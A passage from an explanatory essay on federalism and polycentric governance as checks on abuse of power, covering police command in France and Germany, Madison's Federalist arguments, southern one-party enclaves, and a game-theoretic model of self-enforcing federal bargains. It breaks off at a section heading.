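# Federalism and polycentric governance as checks on concentrated power

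## What it means to divide authority among many centres

Under federalism, a national government and several regional governments rule the same people, each with some powers that the other cannot take away. It is one of several arrangements that spread public authority over many bodies instead of placing it all under one chain of command. Confederations are another, as are polycentric systems, in which many formally independent bodies, some with a single task such as running a water supply, take account of one another under shared rules. In *Federalism*, a primer for people who draft constitutions, Bulmer (2017) gives the usual reasons for choosing a federal system: it suits large countries and culturally divided ones, lets regions try out policies, and opens more public offices to more people. He also mentions protection against too much power collecting in one place.

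It is hard to judge whether federalism gives that protection without first defining some terms. People often use "federal" and "decentralized" interchangeably, but a country can easily be one without being the other. The national government is usually called the centre, and the states, provinces or regions that share authority with it are called the units.

### Who commands the police

Command of the police is a useful power to start with, since whoever holds it can have people arrested.

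France is a unitary state, which means the centre may lawfully change or abolish the powers of every level below it. Its two state forces, the civilian national police and the military gendarmerie, both have jurisdiction over the whole country. *Les rapports entre police et population au prisme du modèle français de police* (2021) describes the French model as centralized and dominated by the state. A prefect represents the government in each department, the main administrative district. According to the Préfecture de la Drôme's *Quelles sont les missions du préfet ?*, the prefect has authority over both forces in keeping public order. A French government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes this role as the local form of the interior minister's single national authority, except for judicial and military missions. An order about a demonstration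 in Lyon can therefore pass from the minister to the prefect to the officers without any regional parliament having a say.

Germany is a federation, and its 16 states, called Länder, are generally responsible for policing. Each has its own force and its own police law, as the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Fighting Crime and Preventing Threats* sets out, while the two federal forces deal mainly with borders, railways, aviation security, and serious or politically motivated crime. A chancellor who wants help from a state's police normally has to ask that state's government. Polizei NRW's *Organization of the NRW police* puts the staff of the state forces at more than 300,000 and that of the federal forces at around 39,000.

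Germany's states, the Länder, normally control their own police, but the constitution allows an exception. Under Article 91 of the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), the federal government may take command of a Land's police if there is an imminent danger to the existence or democratic order of the federation or of a Land, and the Land in question is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The federal government must return control once the danger has passed, or earlier if the Bundesrat, the chamber through which the Länder take part in federal lawmaking, demands it.

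The central government of a confederation may have little or no police force. The United States was a confederation from 1781 to 1789, under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. Bulmer notes that Congress could not levy taxes directly and depended on the state governments to carry out its decisions. If a state did nothing, Congress had no officers of its own to enforce a decision on citizens. Many scholars would also call the present European Union a confederation, although it has several features of a federation. Roché (2011), in *Federalism and Police Systems*, writes that its member states alone are responsible for internal security.

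The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) gives six typical marks of a confederation, of which any given case may show only some:

- members may legally leave;
- the centre exercises only the authority that members delegate to it;
- members can veto many central decisions;
- those decisions bind the member governments and do not reach citizens directly;
- the centre has no taxes or elections of its own;
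- members do not give up authority for good.

In a confederation, the units delegate powers to the centre, while in a unitary state the centre delegates powers to the units. In a federation, the centre and the units each hold core powers that the other did not delegate and cannot take back.

### Riker's definition

The American political scientist William Riker put this last idea into a definition in his book *Federalism* (1964). On his account, a constitution is federal if it meets three conditions:

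1. The same people, on the same territory, live under two levels of government.
2. In one area or more, each of those levels is autonomous.
3. There is some guarantee of each government's autonomy in its own sphere.

Germany meets all three conditions. France fails the second and third because its central government can lawfully intervene in any matter that a region handles. A pure confederation fails the first because its central government has authority over the member governments but not directly over their people.

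Riker's definition requires only one area in which each level of government is autonomous, and he allowed the guarantee of that autonomy to be "merely a statement in the constitution". A country could therefore qualify as a federation while its centre ran nearly everything, or while its rulers ignored the statement. The definition is useful for sorting constitutions, since anyone with the text can apply it, but a country can meet it whether or not the guarantee works.

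Da Silva (2023), in *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, reaches a similar definition through philosophy. In a federal system, he argues, at least two bodies have the final say over at least one subject, and no other body may properly replace their decisions or fine them for making the wrong ones. "Final say" helps explain Riker's word "autonomous". If a minister can overrule a region's decisions about its schools, the region has some influence over them but not the final say.

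### Delegated power and guaranteed power

Following Riker, *Are Federal Systems Better than Unitary Systems?* (Gerring, Thacker and Moreno, 2007) treats the crucial distinction as being that the units of a federation hold their power by constitutional right. A unitary state may give its regions a great deal of power, but the centre can take it back.

Washington, D.C. shows how a central government can take back power it has delegated. The capital is a federal district and not a state, and JURIST's *Trump declares crime emergency in DC, places police under federal control* (2025) traces the president's unusual authority there to that status. The city's residents elect a mayor under the Home Rule Act, which Congress passed in 1973, but Section 740 of the act lets the president call on the city's police in an emergency. Donald Trump did so on 11 August 2025. His order, the White House's *Declaring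 a Crime Emergency in the District of Columbia* (2025), required the mayor to provide the services of the Metropolitan Police for federal purposes for as long as the act permits, and gave the Attorney General the authority to direct her. The limit is 30 days unless Congress votes to extend it, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Declaring a Crime Emergency in the District of Columbia* (2025) explains. Section 740 gives the president no claim on the police of neighbouring Maryland and Virginia, which are states.

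At first sight Germany's Article 91 looks much the same: an emergency, and the centre takes over the local police. The difference lies in who can stop it. In Washington the body that decides on an extension is Congress, which is part of the centre, and Congress could also rewrite or repeal the Home Rule Act by ordinary legislation. In Germany the Bundesrat can end the takeover on any day it likes. Nor can an ordinary law remove the Länder's general responsibility for state functions, because Article 30 of the constitution lays it down, and an amendment needs two thirds of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the Bundesrat. The Parliamentary Council put one thing out of reach even of that majority. No amendment may touch the division of the federation into Länder or their participation, in principle, in making its laws. (A referendum can still redraw the borders between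 particular Länder. The constitution protects the existence of units, and not the present map.)

Delegated power can still be extensive. Hooghe, Marks and Schakel, in *Multilevel governance*, point to the Faroe Islands, which belong to Denmark but govern themselves so fully that only a thin link remains. The British centre could revoke the powers of Scotland and Wales "in theory", but a government that tried might suffer serious political damage. Even guaranteed power can be weaker than it sounds. India's constitution allocates policing to the states, yet Roché describes India as a federation with a strong centre, because the national government can take over internal security and control of local forces in a crisis.

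The two kinds of power may therefore be hard to tell apart until a national government wants to do something that its regions would resist. Regions keep delegated power only as long as the centre chooses not to take it back, and a government bent on abuse is the least likely to make that choice.

### Three ways to decentralize

Whether a country is federal or unitary depends on its constitution. How much its lower governments actually do is a separate question, with at least three parts. Political decentralization means that lower governments choose their own officials and decide their own policies, for instance through regional elections. Fiscal decentralization is the lower governments' share of public revenue or spending. Administrative decentralization concerns who runs the services and, in an example from Hooghe and colleagues, who hires the staff.

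The weakest form of administrative decentralisation moves hardly any power away from the centre. Roché distinguishes deconcentration, where the centre posts its own representative to the region, from devolution, where a locally elected government receives the powers. The French prefect is an example of deconcentration, because he works in the region but answers to the government in Paris.

Spain ranks high on political decentralization because its regional parliaments have real powers. Yet most of its police serve in national forces, and Roché classes its police system as centralized. The regions have a right to create their own forces, and some have done so. Catalonia departs furthest from the general pattern. According to Bulmer, its own police have largely replaced the two national forces there.

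Malaysia is a federation, but in Bulmer's comparison of public services, its federal government is the main provider of policing, fire services, schools, universities, hospitals and water. The Nordic countries are not federations, yet Hooghe and colleagues report a ranking of forty European countries in which Nordic local governments are at the top alongside Germany's. A Danish town council may well have more to do than a Malaysian state, even though it lacks the state's guaranteed sphere of authority.

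A single score that treats everything below the centre as one block can mislead. In the same ranking, Britain's local governments are among the weakest in Europe, next to those of Malta, Moldova, Georgia and Turkey, even though Scotland and Wales have their own lawmaking powers. Fiscal measures can mislead too. A region that spends a large grant exactly as the centre tells it to will look decentralized if one counts its spending, but much less so if one counts the taxes it raises itself. So a finding that fiscal decentralization goes with less bribery, for example, would not show that federations have less bribery.

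### Levels and branches

The division discussed so far is vertical, between levels of government. Horizontal division separates the branches of a single government: the legislature makes laws, the executive carries them out and the courts judge. Da Silva notes that federalism does not always offer a distinctive approach to horizontal division, though it may require courts that can review laws. A unitary state can have assertive judges and an independent parliament, and each of a federation's regional governments could, in principle, have one person in control of all its branches.

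In practice the horizontal and vertical divisions overlap. The Bundesrat is part of the federal legislature, so it belongs to the horizontal division, but the units also use it to influence the centre. Political scientists call the units' part in governing the whole country shared rule, and their authority over their own territory self-rule. There is a trade-off between the two. Hooghe and colleagues observe that if Flanders wanted full control over its own immigration, it could not also expect to help decide the rules for the rest of Belgium. Shared rule may be as important a check on the centre as self-rule, because it gives the units a vote on what the centre does across the whole country.

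A federation needs someone to settle disputes over which level of government may do what, and that is usually a central court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such courts often centralize power somewhat through how they interpret the constitution. Germany tries to limit this danger by having the Bundesrat elect half the judges of its constitutional court.

### Three kinds of abuse

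"Abuse of power" covers different wrongs, and dividing authority need not affect them all in the same way.

One abuse of power is seizure by the centre, in which a president or prime minister uses national office to escape elections, courts and the law. People who praise dispersed power usually have this abuse in mind. If sixteen governments command the police, for example, a would-be autocrat needs the cooperation of all sixteen or must find a way around them.

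A unit of the federation can also abuse its power. Bulmer warns that federalism may expose minorities inside a region to discrimination and oppression, particularly where borders follow ethnic or religious lines, and that a strong central government may protect them. In such a case, the constitutional guarantee protects the unit doing the harm. Riker ended his 1964 book by telling readers that if they disapproved of racism in the United States, they should disapprove of federalism, a judgment he softened after the civil-rights reforms, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Riker, William H*.

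Officials at every level can also abuse their power without overthrowing anything, by extracting rents. Economists use the word rent for what an official or government takes beyond what its service costs or its mandate allows, such as a bribe for a building permit. It is not obvious whether dispersing authority should increase or reduce rents. Each small government has less to sell and is closer to the people it might cheat. But there are more such governments, and Bulmer points out that corruption can settle into local networks, out of sight of the national authorities meant to stop it.

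The main question is whether spreading authority over many centres limits its abuse better than a single hierarchy does. The answer may depend on the kind of abuse. A rule that stops a president from controlling the regional police can also stop the president from intervening when a region uses those police against a minority. The same rule may do nothing to stop an officer from taking a twenty-euro bribe to ignore a speeding offence.

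## Madison's double security and the problem of local tyranny

The best-known argument that federalism prevents tyranny comes from the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays urging New Yorkers to accept a stronger national government. Opponents feared that this government would swallow up the states. Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), replied that Americans would have a "double security". In an ordinary republic, he argued, the people entrust all their power to one government, and only the separation of its branches protects them from it. Americans would divide power twice, first between the national government and the states, and then among the branches of each. (Hamilton claimed this essay too, but the internal evidence points to Madison.)

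### The founding argument

Montesquieu had published part of this idea forty years earlier in *Spirit of the Laws*. He argued that small republics fall to foreign armies and large ones to internal faults. His remedy was a confederate republic, a league of small republics that was strong enough to defend itself and hard to usurp. A man who gained too much influence over one member would alarm the others, and if he conquered some of them, the rest could still fight him with forces he did not control. Hamilton quoted the passage at length in *The Federalist 9* (1787) because opponents of the Constitution had been citing Montesquieu's view that a republic must be small. He noted that most of the American states were already far bigger than the republics Montesquieu had in mind.

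Montesquieu's usurper begins in one of the members. The American writers also had to deal with one who begins at the centre, perhaps with a national army behind him. Their answer needs four things to be true:

- the units have the means to resist the centre;
- the people who run the units have motives to use those means;
- citizens can side with either level against the other;
- several units can act together.

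In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison described ways for states to resist the national government, beginning with steps well short of war. If a national measure was unpopular in a state, the people could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, the governor could make his disapproval known, and the legislature could put legal obstacles in the way. Madison thought this would be a serious nuisance in a large state, and that the national government would hardly want to confront several neighbouring states doing it at once.

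Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that an official should have selfish reasons to defend the powers of his office. He was discussing the branches of government, but the same reasoning suggests that a governor whose standing depends on his state's powers will defend them even if he has no love of liberty. Madison also expected people to feel closer to their states, which would hand out more jobs and deal with more of everyday life. He did not account for national parties, which can give a governor reasons to side with the president.

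The premise about citizens comes from Hamilton, in *The Federalist 28* (1787). He compared the two levels of government to the pans of a scale, where the people could make either one prevail by putting their weight behind it. If either government invaded their rights, they could use the other against it.

An attack by the centre on the powers of the states would threaten every state government at once, so Madison expected them to exchange letters and plan their resistance together, as the colonies had done against Britain. Hamilton added that the legislatures would spot a plot earlier than ordinary citizens. He also argued that distance would help the states, because an army that had put down one state would have to leave it to fight the next, and the first could then rise again.

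### Madison's arithmetic

Madison thought it absurd that Americans would let a national government build up an army to use against them, but he assumed it for the sake of argument and worked out which side would win.

Madison estimated that no country could keep a standing army larger than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of the people able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. A militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, led by state-appointed officers, would oppose them. The militia would therefore outnumber the army by roughly 17 to 20 to one. Madison's militia figure was, if anything, cautious, since his fractions imply that between 625,000 and 750,000 people were able to bear arms.

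The United States did eventually build a large standing army. *Federalist No. 46*, a commentary by the gun-rights scholar Dave Kopel, concludes that Madison was right about public resistance to one for about a century and a half. Constituting America's commentary on the same essay puts active-duty forces at roughly 1.5 million in 2008–2009, or about half of one per cent of the population. That is well below the maximum Madison thought a country could support, and his estimate has held up fairly well outside major wars.

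Madison assumed that the states would command the larger force, and they do not. No governor today leads a mass of armed citizens equipped nearly as well as the regular army. The modern militia, the National Guard, normally answers to the governor, but the president can call it into federal service. In 1957 Orval Faubus, the governor of Arkansas, used the Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent in army paratroopers and took command of the Arkansas Guard away from Faubus.

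The civilian side of Madison's case holds up better today. Constituting America counts nearly 15 million state and local government employees in 2008–2009, against 2.8 million federal civilians. A president who wants something done nationwide still needs many of those state and local employees to cooperate, or at least not to obstruct. But they may be less independent than their numbers suggest, because their employers rely on federal money and Congress can attach conditions to it.

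### Why small units are easier to capture

Madison himself supplied the main objection to relying on the states. *The Federalist 10* (1787) defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest works against the rights of others or the good of the community. Madison feared majority factions much more than minority ones, which the majority could vote down.

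Madison argued that small societies are more exposed to this danger for two reasons. They contain fewer distinct interests, so a single interest more often makes up a majority. The members of that majority are also fewer and live closer together, so they can more easily discover their strength and agree on a plan. Suppose a faction has 60 per cent of the voters in one of ten equally populated states and 20 per cent in each of the others. With 24 per cent of voters across the country, it would lose a national vote, but if each state decides the matter separately, it can impose its will in the state where it has a majority.

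Montesquieu, by contrast, had written that citizens of a small republic see the public interest more clearly, and that abuses there spread less widely and are less protected. Madison's counterexample was Rhode Island, where a majority of debtors had pushed through paper money at their creditors' expense. He predicted that if the state were left to itself, its majorities would be so oppressive that the factions themselves would soon call for a ruler independent of the people.

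Hamilton also saw that when usurpers take over a single state, its districts have no governments through which to organize resistance. The citizens must take up arms without a plan, and the usurpers, who hold the legal offices and can move troops quickly over a small territory, can crush them before they get started.

Both men believed that the Union would help. Factious leaders might "kindle a flame" in their own states, Madison wrote, but could not set the others alight. Containing a faction in one state offers little to the people who live there, unless outsiders step in. Montesquieu had assumed that they would, because the sound members of a confederation would reform the corrupt ones. But states have much less reason to act together against tyranny in one state than against a central government that takes power from them all, since the governor of Ohio, for example, loses nothing when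 Mississippi stops its Black citizens from voting.

### The one-party South

The American South was the most severe test of Madison's reassurances. Mickey argues in *Paths Out of Dixie* that from the 1890s until the early 1970s, the southern states were pockets of authoritarian rule inside a democratic federation. Conservative Democrats set up these regimes to protect their own careers and clients, and built them around white supremacy and cheap farm labour. Elections continued, but one party won them, and officials kept most Black citizens from taking part.

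Mississippi's method was typical. Its constitution of 1890 introduced a poll tax and a test in which an applicant had to read a section of the state constitution, or understand or interpret it when someone read it aloud. The local registrar decided who passed. Madison had worried most about majority factions, but more than half of Mississippi's people were Black at the time, so the faction that captured the state was a minority. The majority could not vote it out because the faction controlled who voted.

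Madison had imagined the militia defending citizens against a distant tyrant, but the governor who commanded it could also use it against them. During a great textile strike in 1934, Governor Eugene Talmadge of Georgia declared martial law and called out the National Guard. According to *Robert Mickey, Paths Out of Dixie* (2015), Scalawag's review of Mickey's book, Talmadge had hundreds of workers rounded up into what was in effect an internment camp.

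Most of the founders' premises held in the South. The states had the means to resist and strong motives to do so, and they acted together. In 1956, for example, 101 southern members of Congress signed a joint declaration against the Supreme Court's ruling that segregated schools were unconstitutional. But Hamilton's premise that citizens could back either level of government against the other failed. Black southerners had almost no political power in their own states, and for decades the national government would not take their side. The southern states resisted the national government much as Madison had described, but they did so to prevent it from protecting rights.

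To reassure people who feared for the states, Madison had explained why the centre would find such a state hard to deal with. If a state act is popular at home, he noted, local officers carry it out at once, and federal interference only inflames people on the state's side. The centre's only remedy may be measures it will always be reluctant to use.

### Boundary control

Reluctance alone does not explain why the arrangement lasted so long, since Congress and the presidency had ample power to end it. The political scientist Edward Gibson offers a further explanation in *Boundary Control* (2012), which covers the American South, Argentina and Mexico. He argues that a local authoritarian ruler's main task is to keep local conflicts local, which he calls "boundary control". The local opposition usually cannot win without allies in national politics, so the ruler tries to stop it from getting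 them.

Gibson describes three ways of doing so. The ruler writes local election rules and fills local offices so that opponents have no foothold. He gains influence in national politics so that leaders at the centre need him and leave his territory alone. He also tries to control the links between local and national politics, such as party organizations and the flow of public money, so that neither opponents nor the centre can easily bypass him.

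The South had all three. The Democratic Party in many southern states admitted only white voters to its primary, which in effect decided who would hold office. Because the same party won year after year, southern members of Congress gained the seniority to chair important committees. Southern senators could also filibuster civil-rights bills, and until 1964 the Senate never managed to cut off such a debate. The Republicans were so poorly organized in most of the region that Black southerners had no rival party to turn to. Disfranchised people still counted towards their state's number of House seats, which added to their rulers' strength. This helps explain why Mickey calls the enclaves both "trapped within and sustained by" a federal democracy.

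### How the centre broke in

The legal basis for intervention had existed since 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment required the states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws. According to a Hoover Institution chapter (2024), this guarantee went unenforced for generations while southern states openly defied federal law, and then became a powerful weapon for the federal government.

Lawsuits over individual cases achieved little at first. The Supreme Court noted in 1966 that the share of voting-age Black people registered to vote in Mississippi had risen only from 4.4 per cent in 1954 to 6.4 per cent in 1964. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 instead suspended literacy tests in the places with the worst records, allowed federal examiners to register voters there, and required those places to get federal approval before changing their election rules. The US Commission on Civil Rights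 put Black registration in Mississippi at 6.7 per cent before the Act, when the white rate was about 70 per cent. By 1967 the Black rate was 59.8 per cent.

A slow change in local opinion does not easily explain a roughly ninefold rise within three years. Black Mississippians had been organizing for the vote at great risk well before 1965, and the sudden change was in local registrars' power to turn them away.

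Kopel argues that formal resistance to school desegregation ended because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off federal education funds to segregated schools, and that a few deployments of troops did much less. The enclaves also ended in different ways. Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina, the three states Mickey studied, differed in how much violence there was and how far they brought Black citizens into politics.

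### Enclaves elsewhere

Argentina suggests that local tyranny is not limited to the South, where it grew out of slavery and its aftermath. The country returned to democracy in 1983, but in some provinces one family or party went on dominating politics for decades. In *A Rentier Theory of Subnational Regimes* (2010), the political scientist Carlos Gervasoni links this to how the provinces are funded. They receive much of their revenue from the central government, some far more per head than others, and he found that the most heavily subsidized tended to be the least democratic. A governor who hardly needs to tax his residents can spend freely on public jobs and contracts, until many voters, firms and local newspapers depend on him. With only 23 provinces to compare, the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it shows a gap in the reasoning of the founders, who expected a state government's strength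 to come from the support of its own people.

Argentina's federal government can suspend a provincial government and run the province itself for a time, a power the US federal government lacks. President Néstor Kirchner's government did this in 2004 in Santiago del Estero, where one couple, the Juárezes, had dominated politics for most of half a century. The intervention ended their rule but evidently left in place the conditions that had allowed it. Gerardo Zamora, elected governor the following year, then alternated in office with his wife until 2025.

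Cities may be a better remedy because they have governments of their own, which Hamilton wrote that the districts of a state lacked. Gibson counted 18 Mexican states in which an opposition party defeated a long-ruling governor's party between 1997 and 2010. In 15 of them, the opposition had already held the mayor's office in a major city. In the Argentine province of San Luis, a law guaranteed towns a share of revenue, so the governor could not force out opposition mayors simply by withholding money. Most American states, by contrast, can override their cities' decisions fairly easily.

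Differences between American states have not disappeared either, though they are far smaller than they were. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grumbach (2022) scored how democratic each state was from 2000 to 2018 by combining 51 indicators, such as waiting times at polling places, the drawing of electoral districts and rules on voting by felons. He then compared changes in the scores of states that came under Republican control with changes elsewhere. Republican control lowered a state's score by about half a standard deviation, a large effect, and much of the decline came from redistricting and new election rules after the party's gains in 2010. Close party competition, polarized legislatures and changes in a state's racial make-up explained much less.

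The result depends partly on what counts as democratic. For example, automatic voter registration raises a state's score, but a critic might call it a policy on which reasonable parties differ. Grumbach answers that adjusting the definition until both parties score equally would build the conclusion into the measure. That seems right, but readers who disagree with him about particular indicators still have reason to discount the size of the effect.

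Grumbach's explanation is a bigger problem for Madison's argument than the score itself, because he traces the changes to national party coalitions. Mickey (2022), in *Challenges to Subnational Democracy in the United States, Past and Present*, likewise finds that the threat arose from national party competition but takes effect mainly through the states. Madison expected a faction that had captured one state to stop at its borders, but a national party can pursue the same strategy in a dozen states at once.

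### Riker's verdict and a reply

Riker's remark that opponents of American racism should oppose federalism applied a more general claim. In the full passage, which Aranson (1990) quotes in *Federalism: The Reasons of Rules*, Riker says that federalism serves a privileged minority, and that people should judge it by whether they approve of that minority's goals. He thought that in the United States the minority was southern white racists.

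Aranson, an economist sympathetic to federalism, replies that people can protect themselves by moving to a better state, and that uniform national laws might remove that protection. Some six million Black people left the South between about 1910 and 1970, and in the North they could vote, though they did not gain equality. But many others could not leave or did not want to, and a right is inadequate if people must leave their homes to exercise it.

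Aranson's other reply is that the South might soon have reformed itself. Its economy relied on federal spending that senior southern Democrats had secured, and after the 1964 elections they were losing power in Congress. He argues that southern states would have had to make concessions on race to keep the money. He more or less admits that this is speculation, and the pressure he describes would still have come from the federal government. He also concedes that if he had to choose between federalism and racial justice, he would probably give up federalism and hope to restore parts of it later.

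A better reply is that the national government is sometimes the one in the wrong. In 1850 Congress passed a law requiring the return of people who had escaped from slavery. Several northern states responded by forbidding their officials to help slave-catchers or by barring slave-catchers from using their jails. Madison had described this kind of refusal to cooperate, and this time it protected people whom national law did not.

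*Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (2024) takes up the political scientist Jenna Bednar's point that the same state strength that can harm democracy locally may also protect it against an autocrat at the national level. Its American example is the 2020 election, when Donald Trump pressed Georgia's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, to find him the votes he needed to overturn his defeat there, and the secretary of state refused. Georgia's control of its own elections, which for most of the twentieth century had helped to keep Black citizens from voting, prevented the president from controlling the count in 2020.

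Riker's verdict therefore seems too sweeping, but Bednar's point does not mean that a country must accept local tyranny to be protected from national tyranny, because the powers involved are partly different. Mississippi's rulers needed the power to decide who could vote, whereas Georgia's officials in 2020 needed only the power to count the votes and certify the result. The Voting Rights Act restricted the states' power to exclude voters and left the counting to them. That division depends on a national government willing to enforce it. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed federal approval for new election rules, so Mississippi and Georgia no longer needed that approval.

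## What makes a federal bargain hold

When the southern states defied national law, the national government could in the end make them obey. But if the centre of a federation ignores the limits on its own powers, the units have no higher government to turn to, and a court that rules in their favour still needs others to carry out its ruling. A federal constitution therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that every government has its own reasons to keep to it.

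De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, describe two dilemmas that every federation has to solve. It must stop the centre from overpowering the member states, and it must stop the states from free-riding, or enjoying the benefits of the union without paying their share. A common army, for example, protects a state whether or not that state has paid for it. To make the states pay, the centre needs the power to find and punish those that don't. But the centre can use the same power to punish a state for resisting extortion. If the states weaken the centre to prevent this, they can free-ride again.

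### Whether the states could manage alone

De Figueiredo and Weingast begin with states that have no central government. In each period, a state may put one unit into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor θ (theta) greater than 1, and all the states share it equally. They all gain if everyone contributes, but each would gain more by keeping its unit while the others contributed.

Because the states interact repeatedly, they can threaten to stop contributing for good as soon as anyone shirks. Whether the threat works depends partly on the number of states. A shirker immediately loses only its own share of what its contribution would have produced, and in a large group that share is tiny. The largest group that can cooperate is θ(1 − δ)/(1 − δθ), where θ (theta) is the total benefit from each unit contributed, shared equally among the states, and δ (delta) is the discount factor, the value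 today of a benefit of 1 in the next period. With δ at 0.9 and θ at 1.1, the limit is 11 states, so the thirteen original American states would have been too many.

The limit disappears once θ exceeds 1/δ (about 1.11 in this example), but only if everyone can see who has paid. A centre is most useful when the gains from cooperation are modest, there are many members, or shirking is easy to hide.

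### The model with a centre

Now the states pay their contributions to a central government. In each period a state contributes, shirks or leaves. Inspections catch each shirker with probability q. The centre then decides how much to spend on each state and which states to fine. A state's payoff for the period is

(1 − s)[θ(n,z)x − f(z)m] − k − s·c(z)

where:

- k is 1 if the state contributes and 0 if it does not;
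- s is 1 if the state leaves and 0 if it stays;
- x is the amount the centre spends on the state;
- z is the centre's power, such as its right to call up the state militias;
- θ(n,z) is the value to a state of each unit of central spending, which depends on the number of states, n, and on z;
- m is 1 if the centre fines the state, and f(z) is the size of the fine;
- c(z) is the cost of leaving.

Both the fine and the loss a state suffers by leaving rise with z, because an army that can defend the states can also attack one that secedes.

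A state receives θx whether or not it pays, and paying costs 1. If it shirks, the centre detects this with probability q and fines it f(z), so the average fine is f(z)q. States therefore pay only if f(z)q exceeds 1. When shirking is harder to detect, the fine has to be larger, and only a more powerful centre can impose a larger fine.

The centre's temptation is to take everything. If it behaves, it collects 1 from each state, spends x on it, and keeps 1 − x as rent. Doing this indefinitely is worth (1 − x)/(1 − δ) per state. Alternatively, it can spend nothing and keep the whole 1. The states then leave in the next period, and de Figueiredo and Weingast assume that each pays its exit cost to the centre, much as a country might buy off a threat of war. Seizing everything is therefore worth 1 + δc(z), and the centre refrains only if

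x ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + δc(z)).

Higher exit costs let the centre keep more for two reasons. First, the centre would gain more by provoking a breakup, so the states have to leave it a larger rent to make good behaviour worthwhile. Second, the states will tolerate worse treatment. A state will stay as long as x is at least [1 − (1 − δ)c(z)]/θ, and this minimum falls as exit costs rise.

### An illustration

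Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, θ is 2, and the fine and the exit cost both equal z. A state that pays 1 breaks even when x is 0.5. The centre refrains from seizing everything only if x is at most 1 − 0.1(1 + 0.9z).

| Chance of detection (q) | Centre's power (z) | Average fine (qz) | Highest x the centre will accept | State's best result per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.63 | gains 0.26 |
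| 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | none, because the states shirk | no bargain |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | loses 0.10 |

When inspections catch half of all shirkers, a centre with a power of 3 can make the states pay and still leave them better off. When inspections catch only a quarter, the centre needs a power above 4 to make the states pay, but the bargain is worth joining only up to about 4.4. At 5, the states pay but lose at least 0.10 a period, so they would never have joined. If the chance of detection falls below about 22 per cent, no level of central power gives the states a bargain worth joining.

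A state that had already joined a union with z at 5 would stay even if x fell to 0.25 and the state lost half its contribution in every period, because it would immediately lose 5 by leaving.

These numbers leave out the extra output that a stronger centre produces in the full model, which gives the states a reason to accept a higher z. The result also depends heavily on who receives the exit cost. De Figueiredo and Weingast point out that the centre might gain nothing when a state leaves, for instance if secession led to a stalemated civil war. The highest x it would accept is then 0.9, however powerful it is, and with z at 5 a state could gain as much as 0.80 a period. Strengthening the centre to prevent free-riding is therefore most dangerous where the centre can profit from a breakup.

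Even then, the states may not get the best deal available. With z at 3, any x from 0.35 to 0.63 can last. To get 0.63, the states must threaten to leave together as soon as the centre spends less. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a constitution can help by defining in advance what counts as a violation, so that all the states react to the same thing. They also find that the centre will treat members unequally, giving least to those that would find it hardest to leave. They suggest small states such as Montana and Rhode Island might subsidize the centre more than California and New York do.

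### The Articles of Confederation

Under the Articles of Confederation, the central government of the United States had almost no power. Congress was almost certain to detect a state that did not pay, but it had no way to fine that state, so detection did not deter nonpayment. According to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson, Congress asked the states for 3.8 million dollars in 1786 and received 663 dollars.

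In a memorandum that Bednar (1997) quotes in *Federalisms*, Madison blamed the drafters of the Articles for their "mistaken confidence" that the state legislatures would act from justice, good faith and honour. Bednar argues that a federation can fail in this way even if its members all want the same things. Each government benefits when the others keep the rules but gives something up by keeping them itself, so any division of power creates a temptation to break them. The states could not easily correct the mistake, because amending the Articles required the consent of all thirteen. In 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a national import duty.

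The Constitution of 1787 solved the problem in a way the model leaves out. The new Congress could tax people and goods directly through its own officers, so it didn't have to get money from reluctant state governments. This was probably wiser than letting it fine them. Bednar (2008) argues in *The Safeguards of Federalism* that retaliation between governments is expensive and can quickly escalate, so it does little to prevent minor violations. But a central government with its own money could also afford its own army, which the Constitution's opponents feared.

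### Russia in the 1990s

Russia's 1993 constitution gave the president great formal powers, but for most of the decade the federal government could not make the regions keep their side of the bargain. Regional governments withheld taxes, passed laws that contradicted federal ones, and hid revenue in barter deals and off-budget funds. In the model's terms, both the chance of detection and the fine were low.

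Tatarstan, an oil-producing republic on the Volga, declared itself sovereign in 1990 and in 1992 refused to sign a general treaty between Moscow and the regions. In 1994 it obtained its own treaty on generous terms. By 1998, more than forty of the 89 regions had signed their own treaties. De Figueiredo and Weingast's reasoning about unequal treatment fits this only loosely. Tatarstan got a better deal than most, but Russian territory surrounds it, so independence would have been difficult. Its leaders had other things to bargain with, such as oil and votes. Chechnya, by contrast, tried to leave. Moscow invaded in December 1994 and withdrew in 1996 without having won, which is unlikely to have made its threats to other regions more convincing.

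In 2001 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Andrei Shleifer compared Russia with China. Local governments in both countries had considerable control over their economies, but those in China helped new firms grow, while those in Russia tended to protect old firms and extract money from new ones. Weingast and others had credited China's success to "market-preserving federalism", in which local governments compete for business. Blanchard and Shleifer thought the difference lay instead in who controlled officials' careers. The Chinese Communist Party could promote or dismiss local leaders, whereas most Russian governors by the later 1990s owed their jobs to local elections and had little to fear from Moscow.

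Both accounts imply that the Russian centre was too weak, but they point to different remedies. De Figueiredo and Weingast would strengthen the centre only as far as the regions could still restrain it. Blanchard and Shleifer's comparison of Russia with China suggests giving the centre power over regional leaders. That may well be a good way to stop local officials from extracting rents, but it does nothing to protect the regions from the centre, since China is a unitary state whose provinces have no guaranteed powers. Russia and China also differed in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

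### A general alarm that failed

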